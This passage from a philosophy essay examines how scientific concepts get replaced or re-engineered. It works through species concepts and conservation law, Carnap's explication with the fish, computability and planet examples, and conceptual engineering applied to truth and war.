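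The answers depend on which problems are on the list. Chang counts meteorology among the problems that mattered only to phlogistonists, and the chemistry of salts among those that mattered only to Lavoisier's side, so a list drawn up by either side would have favoured its own theory. People in the middle of a change also cannot use the check to find out which losses will be temporary. In 1790, for example, nobody could have known whether an explanation of why metals are alike would be found.

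Judging a replacement by the old concept's purpose works better when the goal belongs to a particular person, because that person can say what they used the concept for. Priestley found that a sprig of mint could restore air in which a candle had gone out, and he thought that plants did this by removing phlogiston. Someone who planted trees in a city to clear the air of phlogiston would have had no reason to stop after reading Lavoisier, because they wanted people to be able to breathe. A collector who wanted a flask of pure phlogiston for its own sake could not have accepted oxygen instead, and would have accepted hydrogen only if they agreed with Kirwan that it was phlogiston.

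## Species: one word, several concepts, and laws that depend on it

Biologists kept the word "species" after abandoning much of the theory behind it, and they have never agreed on what it should mean instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* counts more than twenty definitions in the biological literature. Astronomers voted on a definition of "planet", but biologists have not held a vote on "species". Meanwhile, legislators have written the word into laws that determine which animals and plants a government must protect.

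### From fixed natures to lineages

Philosophers since Aristotle have used species as standard examples of kinds with essences. An essence is a property that all and only the members of a kind have, and that explains their other typical features. Gold's atomic structure, for example, explains its melting point. People who believed that God created each species separately could reasonably expect all tigers to share an essence.

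Evolution makes such a property unlikely. A cub that lacks a trait because of a mutation is still a tiger. Even a trait that every tiger has may not be unique to tigers, because related species inherit many of the same genes. Unrelated species can also evolve similar features, as primates and pandas did with opposable thumbs. New species usually form gradually, so there was probably no first generation of tigers.

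John Wilkins, who has written a history of the idea of species, doubts that naturalists before Darwin generally believed that species have essences. In *"Species" in the Stanford Encyclopedia updated* (2007), he traces the claim that they did largely to the twentieth-century biologist Ernst Mayr. If Wilkins is right, the word "species" was already fairly loose and lost less of its meaning when Darwin's theory arrived.

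Darwin kept the word "species" without defining it. In 1856 he wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that naturalists disagreed so much about the test for a species because they were "trying to define the indefinable". Some relied on resemblance, and others on whether crosses produced sterile offspring. Darwin collected counterexamples to the sterility test and concluded that species do not differ essentially from varieties. He still thought that the groups naturalists called species could be real, rather than arbitrary groupings like constellations.

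Descent has since replaced essences. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is a single thing spread across space and time, and that organisms are its parts. Natural selection can make a trait common only if parents pass it on, so whatever evolves by selection must be connected by descent. Membership then works as it does in a family, where a friend who looks just like one of the children still does not belong. Brigandt's *Biological species* reports that this is still the dominant view among biologists. Some philosophers instead treat a species as a cluster of shared features held together by processes such as interbreeding.

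The difference matters for attempts to bring back extinct animals. In 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced the birth of "dire wolves", which it had made by editing grey wolf genomes in 20 places. By descent they are grey wolves, however closely they resemble the extinct animal.

### Three concepts and one population

Every living thing belongs to many lineages, from its own family to the whole of life. Agreeing that species are lineages therefore does not settle where one species ends and the next begins. Biologists call their rival answers species concepts, and three families of them are especially prominent:

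- Under the interbreeding concept, which Mayr championed and biologists call the biological species concept, a species is a group of natural populations that interbreed with one another and are reproductively isolated from other such groups.
- Under the phylogenetic concept, in one common version, it is the smallest group of organisms that share a common ancestor and that biologists can tell apart from other groups.
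- Under the ecological concept, it is a lineage whose members occupy the same niche, meaning that they live in the same way under the same pressures.

Marc Ereshefsky, a philosopher of biology, showed in 1992 how these species concepts can conflict. Odenbaugh's *Threading the Needle* sets out the example, adapted here to three populations of beetles, A, B and C. Each has its own ancestry and distinctive markings. A lives on oaks, while B and C live on pines. A and B interbreed, but C's members breed only with one another.

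| Concept | Species | Which species B belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetic | A, B and C separately | Its own |
| Ecological | A, and B with C | The same one as C |
| Interbreeding | A with B, and C | The same one as A |

The ecological and interbreeding concepts both give two species, but with different boundaries. Learning more about the beetles would not settle which species B belongs to, because everyone already agrees on where B lives, what it descends from and what it mates with.

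Each concept has difficulties. If C reproduced asexually, the interbreeding concept would not place it in any species. The concept also fails to classify many insects and plants, some reptiles and most microbes, because they reproduce asexually, and asexual reproduction is the most common kind on Earth. It is hard to apply to fossils too, since they rarely show which organisms mated with each other. How the ecological concept classifies organisms depends on how finely one divides niches.

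The phylogenetic concept groups organisms differently depending on which genes one compares. Odenbaugh says that brown bears do not form a complete branch of the family tree, because polar bears descend from the same ancestor. DNA inherited only from mothers suggests this, but most genes in the cell nucleus put polar bears on a branch of their own. The problem is worse in microbes, which often pick up genes from unrelated neighbours, so different parts of one genome can have different histories.

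### One concept, several or none

Monists hold that there is one correct species concept, though biologists may not have found it yet. Some argue for the interbreeding concept because, they say, interbreeding lineages have mattered most in evolution. They must then accept that most organisms belong to no species.

The biologist Kevin de Queiroz proposes a more inclusive kind of monism. He defines a species as a separately evolving lineage of populations and treats mating, niches and ancestry as evidence of separateness. But many other biologists use these criteria to define species. Those who deny that asexual organisms form species, for example, do so because they think a species must interbreed, and more data would not change their view. De Queiroz also needs a way to tell when one lineage has become two, and the usual tests are the same disputed criteria. Deciding whether beetles A and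 B are evolving separately requires deciding whether interbreeding outweighs a difference in niche.

Matthew Barker suggests looking at the effects of species, instead of their causes, to find what they have in common. His example is a South American plant in which selection favoured a flower colour that attracts pollinators. More pollinator visits spread the plant's genes further among its populations, which helped hold the species together. Barker thinks that species in general may be feedback systems of this kind, but he accepts that biologists still have to test this hypothesis.

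Pluralists such as Ereshefsky, Philip Kitcher and John Dupré hold that several species concepts are correct because of what evolution has produced, not because human knowledge is limited. Interbreeding, selection and descent all create lineages, and these do not always coincide. Critics reply that any grouping could then count as a species. Pluralists answer that a species concept has to meet the standards that scientists apply to theories, such as consistency and testability. The interbreeding concept passes because it relies on the testable claim that interbreeding is what keeps a lineage stable.

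Ereshefsky went further and argued that biologists should retire the word "species" because it is ambiguous, and say "biospecies", "ecospecies" or "phylospecies" instead. In 1998 he added that there is no such category as species, because no process unites all the groups that biologists call species, and the features they share, such as being lineages or having members that look alike, also belong to many larger groups. He denied that *Homo sapiens*, the Douglas fir and a strain of bacteria share a rank that no other groups have, but not that *Homo sapiens* exists.

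Brigandt (2002), in *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism*, accepts that there are several species concepts but keeps the general one as a tool for inquiry. Biologists can use it for groups that seem to belong together before they know what holds them together. Rose Novick and Ford Doolittle similarly argued in 2021 that the general concept organises research into how such groups arise. Most clusters of microbes, for example, involve both gene exchange and selection, so biologists need the interbreeding and ecological concepts together. These are good reasons for biologists to keep a general word, but they do not help decide whether B is a species.

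### Genes, cortical columns and other fragmented concepts

"Gene", like "species", has several meanings in science. Classical geneticists used it for whatever inherited difference produces a difference in a trait, while molecular biologists often use it for a stretch of DNA that codes for a product such as a protein. These meanings can refer to different stretches of DNA. A variant that lets many European adults digest milk affects how much of the milk-digesting enzyme the body makes, but it lies inside a gene next to the one that codes for the enzyme. In the classical sense, the variant is a gene for digesting milk, even though it doesn't code for the enzyme.

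Gouvêa and Brigandt compare several accounts of such concepts. Karola Stotz and Paul Griffiths held that "gene" took on different meanings because molecular biologists have diverse goals, and that philosophers should not look for its one correct meaning. Philipp Haueis describes such concepts as patchworks. Each patch is a use of the word suited to a particular scale, technique, range of cases and property, and a general strategy connects the patches. For "hardness", the strategy is to measure how well a material resists some mechanical treatment, though the treatment varies with the material.

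Haueis's account also explains how such a concept can fail piece by piece. "Cortical column" means a vertical band of neurons with similar functions, which neuroscientists once took to be the building block of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. They used the term for columns of several sizes. One patch, "hypercolumn", worked in the first visual area but failed when researchers extended it to an area further along the visual pathway. Elsewhere, key techniques proved unreliable, or the properties meant to mark out columns varied too much. Haueis thinks the concept no longer organises research, but he would retire it rather than abolish it, because researchers can learn from its history how to avoid repeating the mistakes.

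Researchers can also remove a single patch from a concept. Biologists once used "homology", which normally implies common descent, for genes that merely had similar sequences. Similarity does not guarantee common descent, and biologists eventually stopped counting similarity alone as homology. Haueis and Novick call this conceptual housekeeping and observe that scientists tend to put it off until the risk of confusion becomes serious.

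In 2023 Novick argued that the fragmentation is mostly a harmless by-product of scientists extending a concept to new cases before they know how well it fits them. The new cases turn out to differ from the old, and the ambiguity persists because removing it would be more trouble than it is worth and people are good at telling from context which meaning applies. "Species" fits this account fairly well, since biologists developed the interbreeding concept for animals and plants and only later adapted it to microbes. Novick predicts that scientists will make their language more precise only where ambiguity causes demonstrable confusion.

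In 2017, Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers recommended a middle course called selective elimination, which means dropping a fragmented term in some contexts and keeping it in others. Aja Watkins and Marina DiMarco have since argued for replacing "sex" with more specific terms in large parts of biology. Taylor later took a harder line on species. The biologist Jerry Coyne replied in *A misguided philosopher claims that species don't exist* (2019), on the website Why Evolution Is True, asking whether Taylor had been outdoors. Coyne has a point, since the birds in a garden mostly fall into distinct groups, but this observation doesn't help with bacteria.

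In 2000, Ereshefsky conceded that schools and governments would go on using "species" for the foreseeable future, and asked only for care in technical discussions. That advice is hard to apply in law. Biologists who misunderstand each other can ask for clarification, but a court has to apply the word as it stands, often between parties who each gain from a different reading.

### Protecting species by law

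The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 does not define a species, but since a 1978 amendment the word has also covered subspecies and, for vertebrates, any "distinct population segment" that interbreeds when mature. Officials can therefore protect a population of salmon without calling it a species. They can protect a population of beetles or orchids only if taxonomists recognise it as at least a subspecies.

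The snail darter, a small fish from the Tennessee River system, shows the effect of this wider definition. In 1978, in *TVA v. Hill*, the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam because it threatened the fish, and Congress exempted the dam the next year. In *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* (2025), Ghezelayagh and colleagues concluded that the snail darter is only a population of the stargazing darter, which naturalists had described in 1886. Thomas Near, a senior author of the study, told the New York Times that "there is, technically, no snail darter" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, *A tiny endangered fish delayed a dam's construction in the 1970s*).

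Opponents of the Act quickly took this up. Montana Public Radio reported that Representative Doug LaMalfa cited the finding on the House floor while complaining of the Act's "weaponization". However, Legal Planet's *What is a species* (2025) points out that the fish might still have qualified as a subspecies or a distinct population segment, in which case the Court would have reached the same result. The Act did not yet mention population segments when the Court ruled, but its definition at the time was, if anything, broader, covering any group of animals of one species that shared an area and interbred. The finding would have mattered more under a law that protected only full species.

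Changing the concept can also change how many species are in danger. *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) compared how biologists had classified the same organisms under a phylogenetic concept and under other concepts. The phylogenetic surveys found 48 per cent more species, with smaller populations and ranges. If 100 species become 148 and the number of animals stays the same, the average population falls by about a third. For birds the difference may be larger. In 2016 ornithologists re-examined 200 traditional species using a similar concept, and their results implied about 18,000 species worldwide, compared with 9,159 on the traditional list.

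Some of the new species will count as threatened even though the number of animals has not fallen. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List of threatened species, and classes any species with fewer than 1,000 mature individuals as at least vulnerable. Suppose an antelope has a stable, widespread population of 1,800 mature animals and meets none of the criteria for a threatened species. If taxonomists split it into species of 1,200 and 600, the smaller one is vulnerable. In *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* (2007), Stephen Garnett and Les Christidis ask whether the wish to protect animals has influenced decisions to split species.

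A split can be well founded and still have these effects. Taxonomists had treated the giraffe as one species since 1758, most recently with nine subspecies, and the Red List classed it as vulnerable in 2016. Researchers had published genetic evidence of deeper divisions in 2007, and a 2016 study proposed four species. Good Morning America (2025) reports that studies of giraffe skulls and of DNA from giraffes in 21 African countries added support. On 21 August 2025 the IUCN recognised four species: the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes (Mongabay, *Giraffe is now officially four species*).

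The evidence for splitting the giraffe into four species is strong because two of the concepts support the split. Giraffe specialists argue in *Effective conservation and management of giraffe require adopting recent advances* that the four groups have separate ancestries and have been reproductively isolated in the wild for hundreds of thousands of years. Giraffes from different groups do produce hybrids in zoos, so the argument from isolation relies on Mayr's definition, which concerns natural populations, rather than the common paraphrase that members of a species "can" interbreed.

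The IUCN will now assess each species separately, and The New York Times (2025) reported that preliminary data suggest three of the four are threatened. About 7,000 northern giraffes remain, compared with about 69,000 southern ones, a difference that a single total did not show. The fourth species may lose the "vulnerable" label it had when all giraffes were one species. In the United States the decision mattered less, because the Act covers subspecies. The Fish and Wildlife Service had already proposed in November 2024 to list three kinds of northern giraffe as endangered.

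Odenbaugh worries that Ereshefsky's view undermines such laws. If there is no species category, he argues, officials cannot have a duty to conserve species, because nobody can conserve what does not exist. This does not seem to follow, because Ereshefsky denies that the species rank exists, not that the lineages do, and officials carry out the Act by protecting more than 1,600 listed species. As with the list of planets, they need a theory of what the listed members share only when someone proposes an addition.

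The biologist Brent Mishler accepts the legal consequence. He would abolish the species rank and consider every recognisable lineage for protection case by case, since he thinks it wrong to ignore a lineage only because nobody has ranked it as a species. Odenbaugh replies that there are far too many lineages for officials to judge individually, and that nobody has yet written a law that could replace the present one. Odenbaugh would keep the word "species" and redefine it to mean the smallest lineages that a legitimate classification recognises, allowing classifications to use different principles. The statute would then refer to something under any of the three concepts, but an official would still have to choose a classification before knowing whether beetle B is a species.

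Some biologists choose a species concept to suit a practical purpose. Richard Frankham and colleagues argued in 2012 that conservation should use the interbreeding concept, partly because a phylogenetic one would spread limited money over too many small populations that are likely to die out anyway. Robert Attenborough argued in 2015 for a phylogenetic concept in malaria control, because it better distinguishes mosquitoes that look alike but may differ in whether they carry the parasite. Each choice is sensible for its purpose, but a person who values species as such cannot choose a concept this way without circularity, since the concept determines what she values. Frankham's argument avoids this problem because he values biological diversity and treats species as a means of protecting it.

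Coyne and Mayer (2024), in *Carl Zimmer on species and conservation*, argue that people can conserve biological diversity whichever species concept they use. For the beetles, whether this is true depends on which populations are left. Suppose there is money to save only two of the three. Saving A and B would lose one of the two interbreeding species, and saving B and C would lose one of the two ecological species. Saving A and C would keep part of every species under both concepts, and two of the three phylogenetic species, the most that any pair can keep. An official could make that choice without knowing which concept is correct. If A had already died out, the choice would depend on the concept. B and C would be a single ecological species, so the official could let one of them go without losing a species, but they would be two species under either of the other concepts.

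## Explication: replacing an inexact concept with an exact one

Frankham recommended the interbreeding concept based on how well it would serve conservation. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1950) had already described a general method for choosing concepts this way in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. The method, which he called explication, replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum.

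### Carnap's procedure

The first step is to make clear, with examples and informal remarks, which use of the old concept is at issue. Carnap complained that philosophers often skip this step and try to say what causality or justice is before checking that their readers understand the word as they do. Someone explicating "salt" should first say whether they mean table salt or the much wider class of compounds that chemists call salts. In his own work on probability, Carnap found that the word covered two concepts, how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis and how often something happens in the long run. He thought that much of the dispute between rival theories of probability would disappear once people separated the two.

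The second step is to introduce the new concept by explicit rules, often a definition. Carnap then judges it by four requirements:

1. Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are allowed.
2. Exactness: the rules for its use are explicit and connect it to a system of scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: it helps scientists to formulate many general statements, which are laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical.
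4. Simplicity: this matters least, and mainly helps in choosing between concepts that do about equally well on the rest.

Carnap saw little sense in asking whether a replacement concept is correct, because the old concept is inexact. In his view, we can ask only whether the replacement is satisfactory and whether another would be better.

Carnap's best-known example is "fish". In its older everyday sense, he wrote, the word meant roughly any animal that lives in water, so people who called whales fish were using it correctly. That sense survives in "shellfish" and "starfish", and the Oxford English Dictionary still records it as popular usage, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called "piscis" to keep the two apart. It covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and breathe through gills, which excludes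 whales and seals.

Carnap held that when zoologists stopped calling whales fish, they were changing the rules for a word after learning new facts about whales, not refuting an old belief. They could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales and seals and was closer to the everyday one. They preferred piscis, which excludes both, because its members have far more in common, so more general truths can be stated about them. Biologists who classify strictly by descent have since rejected piscis too, because a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon.

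### Computability

Mathematicians could recognise a mechanical method long before they could define one. In long multiplication, for example, a clerk with pencil and paper can reach the answer by following rules, without any ingenuity. A function is effectively calculable, in the informal sense, if some such method gives its values. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given formula of basic logic is valid. If someone had found one, the informal concept would have been enough, because anyone could have inspected the method. But proving that no such method exists requires a claim about every possible method.

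Alan Turing made that possible in 1936 by analysing what the clerk does. A clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, look at only a few at a time, and be in only finitely many states of mind. Turing's imaginary machine therefore has a tape divided into squares, a finite number of states, and a table that lists, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. To add 1 to a binary number, the machine starts at the right-hand digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). A function is Turing computable if some machine of this kind computes it.

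Turing's replacement for the concept of a mechanical method does well on all four of Carnap's requirements. Turing machines have proved able to carry out every method that mathematicians have agreed to call mechanical. The similarity isn't complete, because a Turing machine may need more time and tape than the universe could supply, but Hilbert's question was not about practical limits. The machine's table of instructions makes the concept exact, and the definition is simple enough to state in a paragraph.

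It has also been very fruitful. Suppose a machine H could determine, for any machine and input, whether that machine would ever stop on that input. Then we could build a machine D that reads the description of a machine, uses H to determine whether that machine stops when given its own description, and does the opposite. Given its own description, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. By related arguments, Turing and, independently, Alonzo Church showed that the method Hilbert wanted cannot exist either.

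Church had used a different definition, and Kurt Gödel a third. The three look very different, but mathematicians proved that they pick out exactly the same functions. Studying what a real computer can finish requires another replacement for "calculable", and computer scientists often use one that limits how fast the number of steps may grow as the input gets longer.

### The 2006 definition of "planet"

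Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, treats the International Astronomical Union's definition of "planet" as an explication. Astronomers had discovered Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, and the existing concept did not determine whether it was a tenth planet. The union's committee published a first draft of the definition on 16 August 2006. The Space Review's *Inside the planet definition process* describes the accompanying poster, which showed twelve planets: the familiar eight plus Pluto, its moon Charon, Eris and the asteroid Ceres.

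Eight days later the members instead adopted the present definition, which requires a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Many planetary scientists would keep only the roundness condition.

| Body | Round by its own gravity | August draft | Adopted definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Planet | Planet | Planet |
| Pluto | Planet | Planet | Not a planet |
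| Charon | Planet | Planet | Not a planet |
| Ceres | Planet | Planet | Not a planet |
| The Moon | Planet | Not a planet | Not a planet |

The IAU (2006) reported that the definition of "planet" passed by a great majority, which nobody counted. The often-quoted vote of 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions, was on a separate resolution that made Pluto the model for a new class of objects. Members also rejected a proposal to call the eight planets "classical planets". Schilling, in *Planets and Dwarf Planets*, explains that the majority intended that a "dwarf planet" would not be a planet.

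Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, told Space.com that the definition "stinks, for technical reasons" (*Pluto Demoted*). He objected that Earth and Jupiter have not cleared their orbits either, since they share them with thousands of asteroids. He also complained that fewer than 5 per cent of the world's astronomers had voted, since only 424 were still at the meeting. His objection about asteroids shows that the wording is loose, but Steven Soter's 2006 calculations show a sharp distinction behind it. Earth has about 1.7 million times the mass of the other bodies in its orbital zone, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of the other bodies in its own.

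Other objections are harder to answer. The definition of a planet covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, so it excludes the thousands of planets around other stars. It also makes being a planet depend on location. Under a formula that Jean-Luc Margot proposed in 2015, Mercury easily clears its present orbit but would not clear one at Pluto's distance. This dependence is reasonable for scientists who study how bodies disturb one another's orbits, but strange for those who study what bodies are like, since moving a body could stop it being a planet. Each group's concept lets it state some general truths more simply than the other's would. Carnap's test of fruitfulness therefore doesn't favour either concept until someone decides which general truths matter more.

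Suppose that someone in 2006 wanted spacecraft to visit every planet. New Horizons was then seven months into its flight to Pluto. By the new definition of a planet, the goal had been reached in 1989, when Voyager 2 flew past Neptune, and by the old one it would not be reached until 2015. The vote did not settle whether this person should still care about New Horizons, because that depended on whether they wanted to complete the set of planets or to see worlds that nobody had seen before.

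### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson argued in 1963 that an exact replacement does not help people who are puzzled by the concept they already have. In Chang's example, lukewarm water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other, so it can seem that the water is really neither warm nor cool. A physicist who replaces "warm" with temperature can say that the water is at 30 degrees, and no puzzle arises about that. But the physicist has not shown where the reasoning about warmth went wrong or why it was tempting. Strawson compared this to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

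Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but crude. He said nobody accuses a bacteriologist who cuts specimens with a microtome, a precision slicer, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) agrees with Carnap's method but finds this reply inadequate, because Strawson's questioner, unlike the bacteriologist, wants to understand the pocketknife itself, meaning ordinary language.

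Maher's better reply is that studying the exact concept can help answer the original question. Trying to restate a claim exactly may show that it was incomplete. For example, the seemingly obvious claim that seeing a black crow supports "all crows are black" leaves out what else the observer knows. The statistician I. J. Good imagined an observer who knows that the world contains a million birds that aren't crows, plus either 100 crows, all black, or 1,001 crows, one of them white. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black crow in the second world, so picking a black crow is evidence that a white one exists.

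If the new concept has matched the old in other cases, a result about the new one is also evidence about the old. This evidence can be strong, as it is for computability. Hilbert's question was about mechanical methods in the ordinary sense, and mathematicians accept that Turing and Church answered it because they are confident that Turing's definition covers every mechanical method. The match between "warm" and temperature is much poorer.

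Pinder points out that Maher's arguments keep both concepts in use and compare them, whereas Strawson was objecting to dropping the old one. Strawson allowed that building an exact model of a concept might help, but he thought the important part was explaining how the model relates to the original. This seems right, and it matters for values. A tenant who wants a warm flat may still be cold at 21 degrees if there is a draught. A landlord who points to the thermometer is using an exact concept but has not given the tenant what they wanted. To find out whether temperature is an adequate replacement for warmth, somebody has to ask what the tenant meant by "warm".

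### Similarity against fruitfulness

Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck argue that two of Carnap's requirements, similarity to the old concept and fruitfulness, are in tension. They think a fruitful replacement lets people discover things they would not have found with the old concept. It can do so only because it differs from the old one, so the differences are the purpose of the replacement. But if the two concepts differ too much, the discoveries are no longer about the original subject.

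They also describe how such differences can build up when people explicate a concept repeatedly. Debaters in Plato's Academy used many kinds of argument, including induction and analogy. Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument left those out, and his formal system then covered only arguments that combine two premises of a few fixed forms. Each step made the concept more exact and narrower.

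The tension between preserving what a concept covers and making it fruitful is real for "fish", where zoologists gained general truths by excluding whales. It is weaker for computability. Turing's definition did not have to reclassify any familiar method to be fruitful, because its exactness made the proofs possible. Learning something from a concept therefore does not always require a large change in what it covers, and anyone who proposes such a change to a concept people care about should have to show what we would gain from it.

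### Several replacements, and a purpose from outside

Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, revises the method to fit Carnap's own examples and his later replies to critics. "Piscis" need not be any less vague than "fish", so Brun asks only that a replacement be no vaguer than the original. He also argues that a replacement can be similar to the original without applying to roughly the same things. Ernst Zermelo identified the number two with the set {{∅}}, which has one member, while John von Neumann identified it with {∅, {∅}}, which has two (∅ is the empty set). At most one of these could be what people had been calling "two", yet arithmetic works the same with either. For Brun, the new concept is similar enough if it can be used in place of the old one in the contexts that matter.

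On Brun's account, before proposing a replacement for a concept, one must say which contexts it is meant for and what problems it should solve. Mineralogists, for example, want a test for "harder" that is easy to carry out and helps them identify minerals, and the test must rank diamond above talc. The rule that *x* is harder than *y* if *x* leaves a visible scratch on *y* meets these conditions well, although some crystals scratch more easily in one direction than another. The same rule would not help an engineer who wants to know which beam will bend.

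Explication in this sense serves theories, and Brun counts it as one kind of conceptual re-engineering among several. All of them replace an old concept with one that is similar enough to it and useful for some purpose, which may be practical or political. A law that makes people adults at 18 settles borderline cases for courts and shopkeepers. Brun's examples also include the phrase "enhanced interrogation techniques", which officials used for practices that others called torture. The phrase has the same structure as a respectable explication and may have served their purpose well, so the objection has to be to the purpose.

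Having several good replacements for the number two is harmless because they agree about every sum, but replacements for a concept that people care about may disagree about the cases that matter to them. Economists often explicate "poverty" as having an income below a fixed line. This is exact, simple and fruitful in Carnap's sense, since economists can relate it to health, schooling and wages in many countries. Amartya Sen proposed instead to look at what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of their community. That concept is vaguer, and Brun cites the debate about it as a possible case where a vaguer theory does better overall.

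Suppose a family's income is slightly above the line, but they spend much of it on care for a disabled child and cannot afford enough food. They are poor by the second concept but not by the first. A charity that adopted the first because it supports more general statements would be using a test that Carnap designed for scientists. It could also meet its targets by giving small sums to people just below the line. The charity has to say what it wanted to relieve before it can use Carnap's method to choose between the two concepts.

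## Conceptual engineering and the objection that it changes the subject

Choosing a concept of poverty for a charity goes beyond explication but falls within conceptual engineering. Carnap mainly wanted to make inexact concepts more exact, while conceptual engineers also look for concepts that lead to contradictions, hold back a theory or do moral or political harm. Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, list four options for dealing with such a defect: live with it, improve the concept, replace it for some purposes or abandon it.

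### What conceptual engineers try to change

Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, use the example of a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. If people have so far used "war" only where there is armed force, the philosopher is wrong about that usage, unless the claim is a proposal to change it.

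Philosophers disagree about what such a proposal would change. In his 2018 book *Fixing Language*, Herman Cappelen argued that the proposal would change the word's extension and its intension, the rule that fixes the extension in every possible situation. Sigurd Jorem and Guido Löhr object that no extension is better or worse in itself. Leaving cyberattacks out of the extension of "war" does no harm unless something follows from the omission.

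Edouard Machery thinks that conceptual engineers should try to change psychological concepts, meaning the information that comes to mind by default when people sort things and draw conclusions. On this view, the philosopher wants people who hear "war" to think of disabled power stations as readily as tanks. Löhr and Amie Thomasson think that conceptual engineers should try to change the norms for using a word. On their view, the philosopher wants to change when people are entitled to call something a war, and what they may conclude or do once they have.

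A treaty could change the norms while most people still pictured tanks when they thought of war, so changing the norms is separate from changing what people picture. Koch and colleagues suggest that "conceptual engineering" may name several activities. If someone's goal is to avoid war, the extension of "war" determines which acts would defeat that goal, and the norms determine how people will respond to those acts.

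### Replacing "truth" with two concepts

The philosopher Kevin Scharp has proposed replacing one of the most basic concepts of all. People who use the word "true" rely on two rules:

1. From a sentence, infer that the sentence is true. If snow is white, then "snow is white" is true.
2. From the claim that a sentence is true, infer the sentence. If "snow is white" is true, then snow is white.

Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then by the second rule L is not true, which is a contradiction. So L is not true. But that is what L states, so by the first rule L is true. The two rules together therefore produce a contradiction.

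In *Replacing Truth*, Scharp concludes that the concept of truth is inconsistent. As Eklund summarises the proposal, theorists should replace it with two concepts, ascending truth and descending truth. Ascending truth obeys the rule that lets us infer "'p' is true" from p, and descending truth obeys the rule that lets us infer p from "'p' is true".

Now let D be the sentence "D is not descending true". If D is descending true, the second rule again gives a contradiction, so D is not descending true. That sentence is D, so D holds. But the first rule does not apply to descending truth, so we cannot infer that D is descending true, and no contradiction follows. The first rule does apply to ascending truth, so D is ascending true.

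The two concepts agree about ordinary sentences such as "snow is white", much as rest mass and relativistic mass agree closely at everyday speeds, and Scharp is content for people to go on saying "true" in most situations. Each replacement takes over a different use of "true". People use the word to endorse claims without repeating them, as in "everything the witness said is true". This use requires descending truth, because only the second rule lets one infer what the witness said from the endorsement. Rejecting a claim requires denying that it is ascending true. Denying that it is descending true is not enough, since D is not descending true and still holds.

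A drawback of Scharp's concepts is that someone who accepts D cannot endorse it by name, because "D is descending true" is false and "D is ascending true" does not commit the speaker to D. In *Irreplaceable Truth*, Asay argues more broadly that the concepts cannot do the explanatory and expressive work Scharp gives them. Even if they can, Scharp's account describes ascending and descending truth, which doesn't answer a philosopher who asked what truth is.

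### Whether the new concept answers the old question

Strawson objected that explication changes the subject, and his objection applies to any proposal that gives an old word a new meaning. Conceptual engineers have mostly answered that some revised concepts are still about the same subject, which they call topic continuity. They disagree about what preserves it.

The philosopher's proposal about war can test their answers. Suppose that in 1995 a voter pledged never to support a government that starts a war. Years later her government shuts down another country's power stations with a cyberattack, without firing a shot, and she asks whether it has started a war. The philosopher tells her that it has, although it has not in the sense the word had when she made her pledge. She needs to know whether that answers her question, and whether her pledge now applies.

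Cappelen holds that people can keep talking about the same topic while the extension of their word changes, because topics are less finely divided than extensions. As evidence, he points to how people report what others say and think. For example, it is natural to say that the voter made a pledge about war and that the philosopher has a view about war. Cappelen defends this account against critics in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*.

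On his view, a topic's history unites it over time, much as history unites the stages of a tree or a society, and no single feature has to last throughout. Whether two people share a topic also depends partly on the conversation and on the interests of whoever is interpreting them.

On this account the philosopher probably has answered the voter's question. But the voter can agree that everyone is talking about war and still not know whether to keep supporting her government. Tristram McPherson suggested to Cappelen that the account may fit the everyday phrase "same topic" and, in doing so, show how little that phrase matters for theory. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, likewise thinks that Cappelen has answered the everyday form of the objection but not the theoretical one. Cappelen replies that the disagreements people care about, and sometimes fight over, are the everyday ones.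 That is a good defence of how we report what other people say, but it doesn't help with the pledge.

**Sameness of function.** Sundell, Thomasson and Sally Haslanger look for continuity in what a concept is for. Someone then has to say how to identify a concept's function. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, adopt a modest view, that the function is whatever matters to people about the concept in a given context. One way to find out is to ask what follows when people apply the word. In the case of "war", several things do:

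| What people use "war" to decide | Does it help to count the cyberattack? |
|---|---|
| When allies must come to a country's aid | Yes, if the alliance exists to deter serious attacks |
| When a government needs its parliament's consent | Yes, since the other country may retaliate |
| When soldiers may lawfully kill | Doubtful, since it could permit killing over a power cut |
| Which losses an insurer may refuse to cover | It helps the insurer and hurts the customer |

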